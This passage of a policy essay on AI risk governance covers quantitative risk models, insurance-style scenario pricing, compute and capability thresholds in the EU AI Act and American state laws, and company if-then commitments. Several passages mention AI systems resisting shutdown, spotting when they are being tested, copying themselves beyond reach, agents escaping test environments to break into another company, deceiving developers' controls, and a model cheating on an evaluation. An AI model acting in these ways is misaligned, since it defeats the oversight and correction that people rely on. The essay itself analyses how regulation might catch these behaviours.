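SaferAI, a French non-profit, and its co-authors have built trees of this sort with real inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the procedure, and a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies it in nine models, each for a different kind of attack. The researchers divide every attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, and estimate what the risk would be without AI.

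Experts then look at an AI model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, or on BountyBench, which uses flaws that companies have paid people to find. They estimate how a model with that score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible losses. The researchers also had language models act as experts. The estimates pointed to more effective and faster attacks on more targets, though the main source of the increase differed from one model to another.

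Such models give a regulator a stated reason for setting a threshold at one level rather than another, which a raw score doesn't. Their weakest step is estimating real-world success from test scores, which relies on expert judgement. Experts made the same kind of judgement in the laboratory trial and were badly wrong. Cyber experts may do better because they have a long record of real intrusions to learn from, but it isn't safe to assume so. Researchers could test a few steps directly by running trials in which novice or mid-level attackers work on a cyber range with and without AI, then replace the expert estimates for those steps with the results.

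### Asking insurers to price invented catastrophes

An event tree includes only the disasters that its designers thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep adding to the list, based on an idea from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government gave insurers an account of a fictional bombing in Atlanta, where nothing of the kind had ever happened. The account specified the street corner and the wind direction, and the government asked insurers what the bombing would cost them in damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

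Carpenter and colleagues want separate teams to assess catastrophic AI risks in a regularly repeated cycle. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how large the loss would be, and officials combine the results.

The mathematical version divides all possible catastrophes into three classes: those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that people have already observed. It adds up losses in the way insurers do:

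*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

*X* is the total loss over a period, *n* is the random number of events, and each *Z* is the loss from one event. The expected total loss is the expected number of events times the average loss per event.

In an invented example, AI incidents of familiar kinds cost $200 million a year, and an analyst who relies on experience alone reports that figure. The writers then describe an AI-assisted attack on a payment system. The underwriters give it a 1 percent chance per year and a loss of $30 billion, which adds $300 million to the estimate. The attack was just as possible before anyone described it, but the first estimate left it out because nobody had imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the cost of writing and pricing scenarios, this process gives a more complete and better calibrated estimate than experience alone.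 This result is mathematical, so it depends on how well the underwriters judge events that nobody has seen.

Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" narratives, rich in causes and possible countermeasures, because an underwriter can't price a vague threat. Research on detailed stories gives a reason to doubt this approach, because detail makes a story seem more likely, and each new story can raise the total estimated probability without lowering the estimates for the others. They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which at least prevents people from pricing stories they wrote, and they expect underwriting to curb excessive pessimism by limiting the probability assigned to implausible stories. As with other scenario exercises, it would also help to collect an overall probability before anyone reads the stories.

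Some catastrophes will stay in the first class however long the teams work. The method lengthens the list, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

### False precision

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that numbers make guesses about extinction look precise, and the same complaint applies to these models. A minister who sees the tree's figure of $240 million a year in a briefing will probably not remember that it could as easily have been $24 million or $2.4 billion. An official who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting an input that nobody can check. It would be more honest to say that the risk is serious but unknown.

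Defenders of the models can answer that guesses are easier to see and challenge in a tree than in a general impression. An opponent can argue, for example, that the chance of reaching the control systems should be 2 percent rather than 10 percent. Some conclusions also hold whatever the inputs are. If better manual backups halved the chance of failure, they would halve the expected loss in this tree at every value in the table, provided that attackers didn't change their targets in response. An official can use that comparison without accepting the $240 million figure.

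The history of nuclear power offers evidence both for and against relying on risk models. The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, contained the first full set of event trees for American reactors. Reviewers found that it greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating its overall risk figure as reliable. But the study had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe ruptures regulators had focused on. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of human errors led to the melting of part of the core at Three Mile Island. A regulator could similarly use an AI risk model to decide which safeguard to strengthen and which input to investigate, without writing the model's overall risk figure into law.

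## Statutes that set thresholds before the capability exists

A risk model can help a regulator choose which safeguard to strengthen, but a court can enforce a duty only if its terms are definite. A rule on AI models therefore has to state whom it covers, what triggers the duty, which control it requires and what proves compliance. If lawmakers write the rule before the dangerous capability exists, they have to guess at each of these terms.

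### What lawmakers have to know in advance

A law might require AI models to refuse to help make biological weapons. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can filter every question and answer. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, only they can run a filter, and those who want to make weapons won't. Lawmakers therefore need to know how the most capable models will reach their users.

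They also need a sign that a model has become dangerous enough to require the filter. The laboratory trial in summer 2025 suggested that a model can match a team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and still give novices little help, though such a score would have looked like a sensible choice early that year.

The control itself is hard to describe, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. If the law prescribes a technique, such as a second model that reads every answer, companies may have to keep using it after something better appears. It is also hard to prove that a filter works, since no filter blocks everything. A legislature could require that expert testers fail to get past the filter in 100 hours. To choose that number well, lawmakers would have to know how long real attackers will persist and whether AI systems will do the work for them.

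A shutdown requirement depends more on how the model behaves. The natural trigger is a model's ability to copy itself or resist being switched off, but a model with that ability may also detect when it is being tested for it. A successful shutdown drill doesn't prove that the model would stop in a real emergency. The developer, the firm that rents out the computers and the customer who gave an agent its task can each stop some copies, but perhaps not all of them, and an off switch works only on copies that somebody can find. Switching off a model that hospitals depend on also does harm.

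### Four possible triggers

Lawmakers can tie a duty to the computing power used to train a model, the model's test results, an estimate of the risk, or the size of the company.

Training compute is the easiest measure to calculate. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows both figures before training starts, so it can tell whether the law will apply. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, because compute is a very imperfect guide to danger.

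A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss the new models that have that ability. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would lead to many unremarkable models being trained with enough compute to exceed the threshold.

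Tested capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, and Koessler and colleagues would make it the main trigger for additional safeguards. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning that a duty applies, and by then the weights may already be worth stealing. The result also depends on the rules of the test, as METR found when it had to decide how to score cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

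Risk would be the ideal trigger if anyone could measure it. Koessler and colleagues cite a British nuclear standard under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Those limits differ by a factor of 100, while the middle half of the experts' estimates in the survey behind the outbreak example spanned a factor of 200. With limits spaced like the nuclear ones, two respectable experts could therefore disagree about whether the same danger was unacceptable or broadly acceptable, and a developer would presumably hire the more optimistic one. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive, so they would use risk limits to help set capability thresholds but would not let a risk estimate settle a case by itself.

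Company size is easy to check because auditors already examine revenue and spending. It is a fair guide to who can afford to train a frontier model, but it gives no information about any particular model.

### Europe's presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that a training run of that size then cost tens of millions of euros.

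Because the threshold creates only a presumption, a wrong classification can be corrected in either direction. The threshold mainly determines whether the Commission or the company has to argue first. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

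Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by having testers attack them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular filter or off switch. A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice or, once they exist, European standards. A provider that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The law can therefore stay general while the code and standards change, but a company reading only the statute can't tell how good its misuse filter has to be.

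### The American state laws

Three American states have adopted a common model, which began with California's SB 53.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Who has the main duties | Any provider of a systemic-risk model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
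| Catastrophic harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

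California leaves most of the drafting problem to the companies. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it protects the model's weights. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but no official has to decide which score on a virology test is dangerous or what makes a filter good.

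The drafters still had to make some guesses when defining catastrophic risk. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the size of the harm but not for its likelihood, and the risk need only be "foreseeable and material". The harm must also come from a single incident, so a thousand frauds of $1 million each would not count.

The definition also treats biological and cyber dangers differently. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon even if a person directs every step. For cyberattacks, it covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it blacked out a region, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, whatever the damage. Yet when California passed the law, there was more evidence of human criminals using AI as a tool than of any other kind of attacker.

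New York began with a stricter law. The version its legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). It also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced most of this with California's approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million.

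Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law as part of SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

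### Five hard cases

The table compares three of the triggers on five models that are easy to overlook. An accurate estimate of risk would in principle catch all five.

| Hard case | Training compute | Tested capability | Company size or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biology model | Misses it | Catches it only with a test made for such models | Misses a university or small start-up |
| Model improved after training | Catches it if later training counts | Catches it if someone repeats the test | Catches it if the developer is large |
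| Model distilled from a larger one | Usually misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the developer is large |
| Open-weight release | Covers the developer but not later users | Works before release, but may miss later changes | Misses small publishers |
| Model used only inside its company | Catches it if the duty doesn't depend on release | Catches it if testing comes before internal use | Catches it if the developer is large |

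Training a biology model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion units of genetic sequence takes about 6 × 10²² operations, some 1,700 times less than the American threshold. Lowering the threshold would not cover such a model, because SB 53 applies only to models "designed for generality of output", and the European definition also requires significant generality. A capability test also has to suit the model. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of written questions, which a model that produces only genetic sequences can't answer. California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require another law. Until there is such a law, DNA screening is the more promising control for biology models of this kind.

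SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training. A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original model and 3 × 10²⁵ on later training therefore crosses the threshold. The count excludes the computing a model does while it answers, and better tools that let it use the same abilities more effectively.

The law is less clear if a second company does the later training. The first company's model was below the threshold, and the statute describes a frontier developer as someone who has personally used enough computing power to exceed it, so a lawyer could argue that neither company is one. European guidelines, which the Commission adopted in July 2025, are more explicit. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule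 covers large modifications, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute than that.

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train is below every threshold in these laws. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended law uses California's definition, which does not mention them. A recital in the explanatory preamble of the EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the model that produced the data.

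The legal duties for an open-weight model end roughly at its release, when the danger begins. California treats publishing the model as deployment, so the developer must first release a transparency report. After that, people who download the model can remove its filters, and New York's law does not treat companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A useful test before release would therefore measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, but SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to test this.

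Models used only inside a company were easy to overlook when the danger seemed to come from chatbots. Europe's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when outsiders get access to a model. But it also requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state a confidential summary of its risks, normally every three months. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois.

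SB 53's reporting duty may not cover an AI agent's escape if nobody is hurt. Suppose an agent escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company, as agents did in the summer of 2026, but causes no injuries. Under SB 53, loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would still have to report the escape if the agent had used deception to undermine the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An escape through a security gap, without deception, might not qualify. A legislature that wants early warning should probably ask for reports of escapes that do no damage, just as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

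### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California first tried to write the controls into law with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the 2024 bill known as SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to carry out a full shutdown, and refrain from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from attacks on infrastructure.

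The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters thought this was the right time to act because a developer can build in an off switch more easily at the start and the large companies had already voluntarily promised to test for such dangers. They cited an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

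The shutdown clause shows how hard such drafting is. It applied only to copies under the developer's control, because no developer can switch off a model on a stranger's computer. But a model that has copied itself to rented machines abroad is also outside the developer's control, so the clause did not cover the emergency in which a shutdown is most needed. It would still have been useful for stopping a dangerous training run, or for stopping a hosted model before it escaped.

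The cost test had a different weakness. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $150 million and the price of computing halves every two years. Two years later the same run costs $75 million, and a new model with the same abilities is exempt.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. An expert working group he convened then drew up the principles behind SB 53.

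His first objection is correct, as the biology model shows, but it applies equally to the law he signed exactly a year later, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A crude threshold is tolerable if crossing it means publishing a document, as under that law, but harder to defend if crossing it can mean withholding a product, as under the bill he vetoed. The second objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, since a general chatbot that helps a terrorist is dangerous even if nobody uses it in a hospital or a bank.

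### The 2026 superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September 2026. It had not become law by December. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

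Small differences in wording affect which systems a ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from earlier that month, included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system as good as a competent professional at most desk work would fall under that version but not necessarily under the one Stan describes.

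The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. Europe uses practically the same threshold, but a company included there by mistake has to do some testing and paperwork, or argue that it should be exempt, while the American bill would make it stop work.

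The most disputed part is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", any one of which would make a system illegal. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that they include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to give "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, also lists the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to bypass restrictions to hack into computers.

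Reason argues that these traits describe AI systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in their press release, that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and its criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A prosecutor could cite Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August. Nobody would know whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research until a court decided.

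The sponsors have a serious argument for acting against existing systems. Sanders pointed out that the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, and called it irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar objected that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk. A law that waited for a proven superintelligence might come too late, so the sponsors had to look for earlier signs, as scenario planners do when they choose signposts.

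But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a ban on possessing any system that has one of the six traits. A signpost can be vague if it only prompts officials to investigate, but a crime that carries a long prison sentence needs a test and a threshold for each trait, so that a laboratory can find out beforehand whether it would be breaking the law.

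Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, although it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. But Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, opposed it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The full bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it, so a shorter bill would still need a definition.

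### Keeping a threshold up to date

A legislature that expects its thresholds to become outdated can let another body change them. Europe has gone furthest by requiring the Commission, rather than just allowing it, to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Either the European Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, two years after the Act became law, so granting the power to change it does not ensure that anyone will use it.

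From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it cannot change them itself. If a new training method made the threshold obsolete in February 2027, the next recommendation might arrive in January 2028, the legislature might pass a bill that September, and the change might take effect in January 2029. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 30 times as long in those 23 months.

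The statute also gives the department two criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to determine early, if possible before training, whether the law applies to them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Both criteria favour compute over tested capability, which nobody knows before training. California's updating clause therefore favours the less accurate trigger, which is understandable because companies need to plan.

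New York is between the two. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This is quicker than waiting for the legislature, though it gives unelected officials more power over companies. A reasonable compromise is to let an agency revise the tests and numbers within limits set by the legislature, and to leave new prohibitions and crimes to legislators. A federal law would have to grant that power clearly, because US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024.

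A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If nobody acts, a sunset clause removes a rule that may still be necessary, whereas a missed review date leaves a rule in force even if it is outdated. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it temporarily that November.

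Sunset clauses are best suited to burdensome restrictions adopted on thin evidence. If a state banned the release of certain open-weight models for three years, supporters would have to show that the danger was real in order to renew the ban. A duty to report incidents should have a review date instead, because if it expired, lawmakers would lose evidence they need to decide whether to renew such restrictions. SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, has annual reviews and no sunset clause.

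Unusually, the pause in the superintelligence bill would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and a Congress that wanted to end it might have to fund an agency it disliked. A fixed end date that only a vote could extend would make it clearer who was responsible for prolonging the pause.

### Disclosure, audits and regulation of companies

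The state laws avoid many wrong guesses by requiring disclosure instead of specific controls. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose what investors need to know rather than having the government judge whether a share is a good investment. But an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell the shares, while people who might catch an engineered virus can't opt out of the risk. Disclosure protects them only if someone with power over the company reads the documents and acts on them.

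Disclosure laws can also reward vagueness. California can penalise a company for failing to follow its framework, so a company that promises weekly tests of its biological filters takes a legal risk that one promising "appropriate" tests avoids. The Illinois audits would usefully establish whether a developer kept its promises, but a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing minimum contents for a framework and updating them each year.

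The American fines alone are unlikely to change companies' behavior much. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would face the same $1 million limit per violation in California, but up to $600 million in Europe. Publicity, lawsuits and employees who report their employers may be stronger incentives, and SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation.

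Legislators can also avoid guessing about future models by regulating the companies that build them. Inspectors can check whether a company protects its model weights, keeps records of every running copy and gives its safety staff a way to reach the board, without knowing what the next model will be able to do. These duties still apply when the company improves a model, distils it or keeps it for internal use, which are all hard to cover with a law based on a single training run.

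Revenue is a poor way to choose the companies, however. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a model above 10²⁶ operations. In California it would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it would be exempt from the framework requirement because its revenue is below $500 million. A threshold based on AI research and computing spending would include this start-up. The law should count the spending of affiliated companies together, as SB 53 already does for revenue, so that developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting into smaller firms.

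A shutdown requirement would not need a capability trigger if it applied to companies based on their spending. Any company above the spending threshold could be required to show that it can locate and stop every model copy it runs, which is reasonable even if its current models are harmless. The biological filter still requires a judgement about models, because only some can give dangerous help and a strict filter hinders legitimate research. The legislature could require the filter from companies above the threshold that host models for others, and let an agency choose the tests and set the filter's strictness each year. Neither rule would cover the small biology model or copies that strangers have already downloaded.

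## Commitments triggered by test results and warning signs

Legislators who cannot predict when a dangerous capability will arrive may still agree on what should happen when it does. An if-then commitment sets out the response in advance and makes it conditional on the result of a later test. For example, a developer might promise that if one of its models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will offer that model only with filters that expert testers have failed to break.

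Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped METR develop it in 2023, and he later joined Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy. In his version, a developer whose model reaches a dangerous capability before its safeguards are ready must delay release, and if necessary further development, until they are. People who expect that capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same commitment, because the second group expects to do little more than run the tests.

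Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards worked, auditors and standards bodies would follow, and legislators could turn the results into law, perhaps within about two years. He did not recommend the method for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to watch and react. He also warned that the commitments might not mature in time if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

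### One biological threshold, step by step

Karnofsky's main example begins with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how AI would help. The attacker has a college education and moderate time and money, but no relevant expertise, and uses an AI model in place of an expert adviser. The "tripwire" is advice good enough to give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

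Nobody can measure that chance directly, because the participants would have to make and release weapons. Karnofsky lists substitutes, starting with the most relevant and expensive. Researchers can run a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in, as Active Site did in 2025. They can have a human expert act as a future AI model and advise novices by chat, then build quicker tests from the questions the novices asked. The cheapest option is to give the model a biology exam.

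Passing an examination is easier than advising a real attacker, so a model that fails is probably safe, but passing does not show that a model is dangerous. By 2025 the leading models were passing, so examinations could no longer rule out their ability to advise a real attacker.

Active Site's trial is better evidence but is not conclusive. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, and a group that size would have four or fewer successes about 11 percent of the time even if the true success rate were 10 percent. But an attacker would have to do much more than the trial's core tasks, and the novices without AI did about as well. A threshold should therefore cover both the success rate and the difference AI makes. Otherwise, unusually able novices could reach it without help from AI.

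Because tests are uncertain and models improve after testing, the commitment also needs a safety margin. If a capability grows at a steady rate, a planner can calculate how early to act:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The lead time is the interval between tests plus the time it takes to build the safeguard. Biology has no agreed doubling time, but the UK AI Security Institute estimated one of 4.7 months for cyber tasks in early 2026. At that rate, a developer that tests every three months and needs six months to build the safeguard has a lead time of nine months and should set the trigger at about a quarter of the dangerous level. If the developer had used the institute's earlier estimate of 8 months, it would have set the trigger at nearly half the dangerous level, and the safeguard could have arrived almost four months late.

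The safeguard in Karnofsky's example requires that a determined user reliably fail to get the dangerous advice and that a terrorist group be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A red team can check the first requirement, approving the filters only if it fails to get past them. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not release or even store a model capable of giving such advice. Karnofsky leaves open whether the same should apply to open-weight models, since a risk might justify better security at closed developers without justifying the loss of open models' benefits.

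Somebody then has to decide whether the model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders makes a recommendation, top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people with the final say on safeguards are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue.

### How far company thresholds differ

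Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

The published frameworks cover similar dangers but set the limit in different ways. The table summarises thresholds for biological misuse from 2025.

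| Company | Who might get help | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | A substantial increase in their ability to cause mass casualties |
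| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | Help without which they could not carry out the attack |
| xAI | Anyone who sends a restricted query | Answers to one or more in 20 such queries |

xAI's figure measures how well a filter works, while the others describe what a model can do. The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the previous one, and a company has promised to act at 10 points. If it compares each model with whatever is already available, it will never have to act. If it compares them all with the tools of 2021, it will have to act on the fourth. Two companies could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both keep their promises.

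The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ between companies. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, listed possible safeguards but did not assign them to particular levels.

Companies can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the company's security standard for dangerous models so that it no longer covered some thefts by insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released the first model to which it applied the standard. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to halt development once AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that today's models would already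 have triggered it. Such a promise might have been a bad one, since people in 2020 knew little about how these behaviours would look in practice, but the post raises a fair question about how firmly companies hold to their limits.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this unilateral commitment to pause. The policy separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself. It replaces the old commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

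In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not show from its tests that a model was either dangerous or safe, so the results did little to persuade others. Governments had acted slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, mainly when it has a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the danger is serious.

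Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep would have misled the public. But the same argument was available in 2023, when the company made the promise. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy, the ninth version in less than three years. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but a regulator can't base a plan on a promise that the company can rewrite every few months.

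California's SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can still lower its standards, and the document that the law enforces may be narrower than the company's voluntary policy. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 for California and the EU, applies to models released to outsiders but only in some cases to models used inside the company.

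### OpenAI's safety cases

Under a simple if-then commitment, a developer can continue as before if a test finds nothing. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already write safety cases.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said that structured safety documents should be necessary before anyone continues a frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turned part of this into procedure. Reviewers must assess the model and its safeguards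 before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

If a new model does badly on a biology test, an if-then commitment based on that test allows the developer to release it. A safety case also requires the developer to explain why the test is a good guide, whether the testers got the model's best performance, and what would happen if they were wrong. This is an improvement because it covers dangers for which nobody set a threshold. But a persuasive document is easier to produce than a safe model, and OpenAI's own staff judge whether the argument is good enough.

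### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

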